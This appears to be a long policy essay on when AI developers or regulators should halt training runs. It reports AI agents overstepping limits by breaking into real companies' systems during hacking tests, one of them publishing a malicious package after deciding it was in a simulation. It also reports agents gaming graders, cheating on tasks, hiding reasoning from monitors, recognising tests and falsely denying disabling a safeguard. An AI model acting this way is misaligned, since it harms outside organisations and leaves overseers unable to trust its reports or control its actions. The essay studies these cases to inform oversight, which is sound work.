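In December, Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the method and says it matters most for misaligned traits, because developers could then address the cause. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Both papers also cover traits that no developer set out to reward.

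In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward than attempts without it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts, and that these succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. The average reward is then 0.53 and the covariance is 0.027. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader would rise by 0.027/0.53, or about 5 points, to 15 percent in one round. Real training is messier, but the habit can spread without anyone rewarding it directly.

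Varied training could strengthen the effect, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task, while a trick for one kind of spreadsheet helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis based on a simplified mathematical model, found that with enough variety, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it started out very rare. Van der Weij and colleagues likewise predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across all tasks. Developers can't easily avoid this pressure by narrowing the training, because variety makes models more generally useful.

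### How far to trust written reasoning

Most advanced models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. The chain of thought made the credential case easy to understand, because the model wrote that it was evading the scanner. An admission like that is strong evidence because it is detailed, unprompted, and consistent with what the model did next.

Written reasoning about a grader is much stronger evidence than its absence. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints, on tests designed to tempt them, reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of records but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. At least 7 percent of the records therefore contained such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a tool that reads the model's internal activity found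 signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training rewards reasoning that looks well-behaved, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra relied less on written reasoning than its predecessor, and quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the trend. Korbak said there was no good substitute for monitoring written reasoning.

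### When a model knows it is being tested

A clean test result is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model can tell when it is being tested. For example, a model might misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks of some kind, but recognize nine out of ten tests and behave well in those. It would then misbehave in only 1 percent of tests, and a tester who ran 100 of them would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. If the model never recognized a test, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

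According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what can be concluded from the alignment results it relied on, including the halved rate of serious flags. A model that recognizes a test would not necessarily behave worse outside it, but the tester cannot tell whether it would.

Tests of reward-seeking have the same problem. Højmark and colleagues found models that spotted the conflict between grader and user, concluded it was a trap, and sided with the user because they expected a grader to reward that. This is partly why the researchers put the grader's preferences into training documents instead of stating them in the task. They doubt the method will keep working if future models can tell that someone has altered their beliefs.

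Monitoring models during ordinary work avoids some of these difficulties. But outside testers found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their review began, so the absence of warnings from those runs was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Whether unexplained deception should be enough

Developers have a serious case for halting a run whenever a model deceives people and nobody can explain why. They use a model's test results, its reports and its written reasoning to decide whether it is safe, and deception makes all three less reliable. A high score on a hacking test is alarming, but the developer can still measure the next checkpoint. Waiting may also make the deception harder to investigate, if later checkpoints write down less of their reasoning and recognize more of the tests. A halt of a few days would be a small setback by comparison.

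The objection to such a rule is that it would stop most current runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as Mowshowitz reports. Højmark and colleagues find signs of reward-seeking in models from several developers, and cheating is common enough that researchers compare its rates between companies. If a developer ran 50,000 agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 contained an unexplained lie, the rule would require a halt every two days on average. Staff would soon accept poor explanations to get back to work.

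If every frontier run produces deception nobody understands, someone who favors the rule could consistently argue that every run should stop. But that argument for a general pause gives an official no reason to halt one company's run today and leave another's alone. A single lie also provides almost no evidence about whether the model could cause a catastrophe or how soon.

A narrower rule, which is easier to defend, would require a short halt if a checkpoint in training disabled a safeguard or lied about one, long enough to rerun the episode under changed conditions. A longer halt would need evidence that the behavior was becoming more common from one checkpoint to the next. Under this rule, the false denial in October would have justified immediately blocking agents from editing monitoring code, since the agent was doing office work at the time. It would have justified stopping a training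 run only if tests on successive checkpoints had shown that the run was making such behavior more frequent.

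## Anthropic's review after OpenAI's disclosure: evidence from another company's model

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

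### What the search found

All six runs took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

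In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company whose web domain had the same name, and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a newer model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

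The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic at first dated the earliest incidents to April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in August through a much wider search. In January, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed another organization's systems, also during a test that the same contractor had built. Anthropic found no other cases as serious. Its July search had found three of the four incidents now known, and the January one went unnoticed for about seven months.

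### An open connection and a broken barrier

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, partly because Claude had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems as well: Claude may have interpreted evidence so that it could keep believing it was in a simulation, and it was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A developer's early assurance that its incident is unlike a rival's therefore deserves little weight.

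The circumstances of the two companies' cases were more alike than the ways the models reached the internet. In both, a model was taking a hacking test with its usual safeguards off and struggling to complete the task, and nobody was watching closely enough to step in. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic good reason to review its own tests, but it was poor evidence of what the review would find. Anthropic found all six runs because it searched for internet access by any route. A search only for models breaking out of a sealed environment would have missed them.

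### What Anthropic halted

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It confirmed the incidents the next day.

Anthropic also paused some training, though less than some reports suggest. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) says the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic itself reported a narrower pause of several weeks, covering "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models", meaning the reinforcement learning practice tasks it considered most dangerous. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some tasks still awaited a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic did not report pausing pretraining. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes no test result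 that triggered the pause, and says the pause was meant to give Anthropic time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of the test environments.

Anthropic strengthened its barriers because OpenAI's models had broken through a sealed one, although Claude had not done so in any of the incidents. When Anthropic checked recent internal tests, it found no such escape, but it did find that models had made use of configuration mistakes, without compromising anything outside the test environment.

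### When one model is evidence about another

Inferring a problem at one company from an incident at another is most reliable when the two share a contractor, but this inference is also the narrowest. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during the same kind of test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed the following week. Anthropic's review, prompted by OpenAI's earlier breach, had led within days to the discovery of a separate OpenAI incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, whose fictional company name happened to match a real domain, and says it affected models from several customers.

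Knowing about the open connection was enough to infer that every model in that environment could reach the internet, but not to infer anything about tests run elsewhere. The remedy was to fix the environment. Irregular also argues that the attacks are weak evidence about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in.

Similar capability is evidence that a rival's model could do the same harm if it tried, but it is a poor guide to whether the model would try. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried to break the rules, but UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier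 model evaluations* found no clear tendency for more capable models to do so more or less often. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

In a separate July test with internet access deliberately switched on, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts depend partly on how many runs each model had, so they do not show that Mythos 5 was eight times as likely to misbehave.

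Similar training is better evidence about what a model will do, provided the models share the part of training that caused the problem. Both companies have pointed to flaws in their reinforcement learning tasks. To test that explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real tasks that allowed cheating, then ran it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

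This experiment is the strongest evidence that one company's incident can reveal a danger at another, because it reproduced behavior like that of OpenAI's agents in a Claude model by changing the training. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, so the Claude model may have recognized that it was being tested. The experiment also suggests that the danger depends on how much cheating each developer's training happens to reward, which outsiders cannot see. During a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in its training mix for faults that included reward hacking. In February, it had discarded three days of a training run after a model began writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer. An official would need the same kind of information from a rival before concluding that the rival's run had the same problem.

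Developers sometimes train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model can pick up habits as well as skills, but mainly those that appear in the outputs. If the original cheats once in 10,000 tasks, 100,000 of its outputs would contain about ten examples of cheating, and the new developer might filter them out or train the habit away. Distillation from a model that cheats constantly is more worrying. In either case, someone first has to show that distillation took place and roughly how much of the new model's training came from it.

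The most direct approach is to run the same test on a rival's model. Anthropic (2026) did this by testing models from six developers in simulations of misaligned behavior. But outsiders can usually test only released models, and a decision to halt training concerns a model that has not been released.

### How much cheating rates differ

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was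 still using.

| Developer | A model with a lower rate | A model with a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 15 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, a difference much too large to be chance. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

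These figures are evidence against the idea that frontier models are similar enough for one company's incident to justify halting another's run. Even Google's two models are 55 points apart, so a developer's previous model may also be a poor guide to its next one.

But a low rate in this test would not show that a rival's model is safe. Gray Swan tested released models on everyday tasks, whereas the July incidents involved older models taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards. The worst behavior may also be too rare for such a test to catch. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, 1,000 runs would have less than a 10 percent chance of including an incident.

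### Searching logs, holding work and halting a run

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a company's training has a dangerous fault. A competitor then reports an incident, and the official judges that there is a 40 percent chance that its cause is common across the industry. If the cause is common, the chance that the company has the fault is 60 percent; if not, it is still 5 percent. The overall chance is therefore 27 percent, which gives the official a strong reason to look for the fault but only a weak reason to stop the run for months. If the company then runs a search that would detect an existing fault three times in four, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

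An order to search logs should therefore need the least evidence, just a real incident elsewhere and a specific reason to think the company could have a similar problem. Anthropic found its first three incidents in about a day, though the later search was far larger. The people harmed may not know anything has happened, and only the developer and its contractors hold the records. The order should cover outcomes, such as unexpected internet access, and not only the flaw the other company found. Because a company has an incentive to overlook its own failures, an outside reviewer should also check some of the records. Anthropic planned to give METR access to all its transcripts for this purpose.

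A short hold requires evidence that the company is now exposed to whatever caused the other company's incident. Irregular's discovery that its environment was connected to the internet was enough reason to stop every customer's tests there, even if a customer's model hadn't attacked anyone, but not to stop those customers' training. Holding part of a training run would require a cause within the training, such as giving agents that can reach outside systems practice tasks known to reward cheating. The hold should last only as long as it takes to check for the fault and fix it.

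An official should have evidence from a company's own model or systems before halting its whole training run. An incident at another company can suggest that the model is capable of serious harm, and perhaps that it has a way to cause that harm, but it cannot show how soon this run would do so. The exception is a model built from the same weights as the dangerous one, so an emergency order may have to cover derived models.

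### Stopping one company for another's failure

A developer that spent months securing its tests could fairly object to losing weeks over a rival's failure to secure its own. The rival might even gain from the delay, so its claim that every developer has the same problem needs independent confirmation.

Aviation regulators accept some of this unfairness. When they grounded the 737 MAX, they stopped even airlines that had never crashed one, because those airlines flew the same design, but they did not ground Airbus aircraft. Two developers' models are usually more like aircraft from different manufacturers that may share a part, so a fair order would require every company using the part to stop using it until it has been inspected. A company that can show it doesn't have the part, or has already fixed it, should be free to continue.

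Halt orders based only on reported incidents would also penalize the companies that search hardest. Anthropic found its January case by searching about 481 million transcripts, and a developer that has reported nothing may not have searched. Companies would have less reason to search if reporting what they found led to a halt. Requiring the same search from every developer exposed to the same cause, including those with no known incidents, would reduce the advantage of not searching.

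## Warnings from inside the companies

An official who orders a company to search its logs must trust the company to look in the right places. Employees can identify the run and the night when something went wrong, and sometimes know that a manager told people to continue. They can also be mistaken, be resentful or have outdated information. In the autumn of 2026, several safety staff left OpenAI and Anthropic amid public disputes, but their public statements contained very little that an official could have used to identify which run to stop.

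### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press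 Journal, 2026) says the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the breach.

The researchers gave their side on October 8. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety had told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight groups, says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation during it, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies. The letter says that board members and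 executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the news site The Information.

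Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have found real violations in contacts that the researchers considered part of their jobs. Neither side has published the messages or the policies, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

An official deciding whether to halt a run would not need to settle this dispute, because neither account includes a claim that a particular run was dangerous. The letter's main claim about the technology is that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already said this publicly about the models' written reasoning. The trend is serious and measurable, and it supports the letter's proposal that companies should not make changes that further hinder monitoring, but it is not a reason to stop a particular run immediately.

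### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the trade site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

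As reported, both warnings were judgements about companies, not facts about a model. Robinson's still deserves a follow-up interview, because someone who assembles safety reports may know which results the company argued over and which it left out. But a judgement like "the culture is broken" should not be enough to halt a run, because it would be just as good a reason next month, and nobody could say what the company had to fix before restarting.

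In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* faulted them for offering few details. The signers said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. A vague warning may therefore come from someone who knows a great deal but can't legally share it, which is a reason to give employees a confidential way to report the details.

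Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. So many signatures suggest that worry is common among people with inside knowledge, but they are no substitute for a detailed observation of a training run.

### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees gave a more useful warning, telling executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from an October 29 letter to Sam Altman from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. Constantin notes that the lawmakers took it from *The New York Times*, so it is several steps removed from the employees. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August 31 reply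 to an earlier letter from Casar.

OpenAI was not running its automated monitors on the tests that led to the attack, so if the account is accurate, the employees' complaint was correct and important. An engineer could probably have checked it in an afternoon by listing the current tests and their monitors. The complaint alone would not have justified halting training, because a missing monitor does not show that a model is dangerous, but it would have justified holding the unmonitored tests until engineers had attached the monitors. Like the internal team that saw agents using the message board in May, these employees knew some of the relevant facts but apparently had no power to stop anything.

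### What makes a report strong enough

An insider's report is mostly useful for leading officials to better evidence. Within a few hours, an official should be relying much more on the company's records than on the person who pointed to them.

A warning is much more useful if the person giving it saw the event, because a witness can describe what was on the screen and answer questions about it. Someone who heard the story from a colleague can only say who told them. The warning should also name the training run or the model. A large developer may have dozens of training jobs going at once, and if the complaint is about "the new model", the company can truthfully answer about the wrong one.

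Documents or logs are better evidence than a description, but the reporter does not always have to copy them. An alert's number may be enough, because the company's system should have a record with that number. Giving the number also exposes the reporter to less legal risk than handing over the file.

Someone should be able to check an insider's claim within hours, as with "an agent reached an outside computer last night." The claim that "the model is hiding its real goals" would be worse if true, but it can't be checked that quickly.

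A second source strengthens a warning only if it is independent of the first. Two employees who read the same message in the company chat are effectively one source. Independent witnesses are most valuable when the event left no record, such as when a manager tells the night shift in person to ignore a certain kind of alert.

Requiring all of this before taking any action would set the bar too high. A first-hand account of a named run is enough to demand records, since producing them takes a few hours of staff time. A pause of a day or two is justified only if the records support the account or the company cannot produce them. A longer pause should depend on what investigators find.

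### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer calls a regulator at 9 a.m. on a Thursday. At 10:40 the previous night, a monitor flagged an agent in a reinforcement learning run, R-17, for connecting to a computer outside its practice environment. Twelve minutes later, a manager closed the alert with the note "known test behavior", and the run continued. The engineer saw this happen and gives the regulator the alert's number and the name of a colleague on the same shift, but has no copy of the logs and does not know whether anyone traced the connection.

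The regulator should first tell the company to preserve its records, then ask whether R-17 is still running and whether its agents can still reach outside computers. It should then request the alert, the reasons for closing it, and the network log from 10 p.m. onward. Asking for every alert that staff closed that night would help hide who called. Meanwhile, a second official should phone the colleague and ask what happened on the shift, without repeating the engineer's story.

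| What the regulator knows by 3 p.m. | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The company has no such alert, and the colleague remembers none | No hold, but check whether anyone deleted records |
| The alert is real, and the log shows a connection to a server the run was allowed to use | No hold |
| The alert is real, and nobody can say what the agent reached | Hold R-17 for 48 hours while staff trace the connection |
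| The agent got into another company's system | Hold R-17, cut its network access and warn the other company |
| The company will not or cannot produce the log | Hold R-17 until it does |

The manager's note would not count as an explanation, because it puts the event in a familiar category without identifying what the agent reached. OpenAI's responders made much the same mistake with the June 27 alert.

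A developer that lets agents run code should be able to say where they connected last night. One that can't has no way to rule out the engineer's report, which justifies holding the run, though this may seem harsh when an ordinary fault could explain the missing log. The engineer's account is evidence that there is a route and little time to act, but it offers almost no evidence about whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The regulator would need to show that it could to extend the hold beyond 48 hours.

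### What the law protects

The main law written for such reports is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the example would probably qualify, but a contractor would not, nor would a programmer in another department who happened to see the alert.

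The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A violation is often easier to establish, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who sees a company train past its own published limit can report that without estimating the harm it might cause.

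SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's superiors, and to other covered employees with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If a company punishes an employee who reported, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

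Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list, so SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's contact with METR, even if OpenAI did fire him over it. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, but a training run can be dangerous without breaking any law.

There is no federal equivalent yet. In 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman what OpenAI had changed in its employee agreements to let staff take concerns to federal regulators without penalty, as Press Herald (2024) reported. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of security lapses and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill has not become law, so the House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October asked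 him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

### Reasons to distrust an insider

Someone whom a company has passed over or dismissed may want to hurt it. That is a good reason to discount a judgement such as "they don't care about safety", which depends heavily on who is making it. The person's motive matters much less when they cite an alert number, because the record of the alert is the same whoever reports it.

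Employees also see only part of what happens. The engineer in the example saw the manager close the alert, but another team may already have been tracing the connection. The regulator should ask its first questions before any hold, because the answers would show whether this was so. Executives have partial views too. In early July, OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

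Companies have a stronger complaint about trade secrets. Frontier model designs are worth stealing, and Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company has reason to worry about private chats with outsiders after that. But a regulator can find out whether a run continued after an alert without learning how the model works. A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The law would not clearly cover a report about a run that was dangerous but legal.

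A rival could also encourage a false report, or an employee about to join a rival could make one. Billions of dollars are at stake, so regulators should expect someone to try. Officials can ask callers about their ties to competitors, and knowingly lying to a federal official is already a crime. The best protection is to check before stopping anything, since a false story about R-17 would then usually mean only an afternoon of searching for the developer. If the regulator had to halt the run based on the call alone, rivals would have good reason to plant such stories.

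### What silence is worth

If a run were dangerous, some of the people working on it would probably notice. Their silence is reassuring only to the extent that they would speak up if they did.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a run has a serious fault, and that 20 employees would know about it if it did. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all 20 would stay quiet would be about 1 percent. Hearing nothing would lower the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting to 2 percent, the chance that all 20 would stay quiet would be about 67 percent, and hearing nothing would lower the chance of a fault only to about 7 percent.

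Korbak and colleagues say that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. All of them were critics of OpenAI, which denies firing anyone for speaking out. But whatever OpenAI intended, employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs, and cannot tell which rule they broke, have good reason to keep quiet. Because the same event frightens everyone at once, the silence of 20 employees may be little more informative than the silence of one.

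Officials can estimate how afraid a company's staff are to report problems by counting the minor complaints they send in. If staff regularly report late tests or badly labeled alerts, a month without a serious report is fairly reassuring. But a lack of reports about a particular run is almost no evidence that the run is safe if the channel has never received any reports at all.

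## Anthropic's pause promise and its delayed training run

The fact that a company's staff have raised no concerns is weak evidence that a training run is safe. A developer can set a higher standard by refusing to train a model until it can show that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in 2023 and replaced it with a much narrower one in February 2026. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed a training run anyway, though it had seen no sign of danger.

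### The 2023 promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous microbes. Each level matched certain dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could put the matching safeguards in place.

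A test score would start the process. Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning score low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning score at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, when it would still need about 1.5 times as much to become dangerous.

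If a model reached the warning score and the next level's safeguards were ready, training could continue. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause the run and check whether the test had been too cautious. Training could resume if Anthropic confirmed that the model was not close to the next level. If the model was close, the run would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights immediately and executives would decide whether to delete them.

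This required much less evidence than an emergency order would. A warning score supports only the capability claim, but Anthropic did not also have to show how the model could cause harm or that time was short. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said that dangerous models from rivals would not excuse dangerous models of its own.

### What replaced it

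Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

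Some commitments to delay remain, mostly for "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
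| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can strongly argue that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Whether Anthropic must delay a training run now depends largely on evidence about its competitors. In 2023, a test of Anthropic's own model could be enough to stop a run. Under the new policy, the company must stop after the same result only if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has made no promise to delay. It may then argue that its own models add little to the risk others already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit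 Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as security able to keep out the most capable state hackers. And tests had left a "zone of ambiguity" in which Anthropic could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to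 show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

The ambiguity explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it is a poor reason for Anthropic to go ahead. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a rule that requires evidence of safety should lead to more caution. Anthropic says it was cautious in such cases and added the safeguards. Competition is the stronger reason to go ahead, and Firstpost reports that the company also cited it in a statement to Business Insider.

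Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so a revision was not in itself surprising. The timing makes the criticism more serious, because a promise to stop does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it as the stopping point gets closer. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

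### The delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided that training these models required better alignment and security than it then had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects. Other research continued.

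Amodei said that the decision was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI, by contrast, had slowed its work in August after a breach and worrying test results. In September, however, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it. This evidence gave reason to worry about the next generation of models in general, but it did not show that Anthropic's next run was dangerous.

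Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying the run. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Someone with access to the company's earlier schedules could check. Outside evaluators may be able to do so, because Anthropic has given them access much like that of its employees.

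### How six weeks became two or three days

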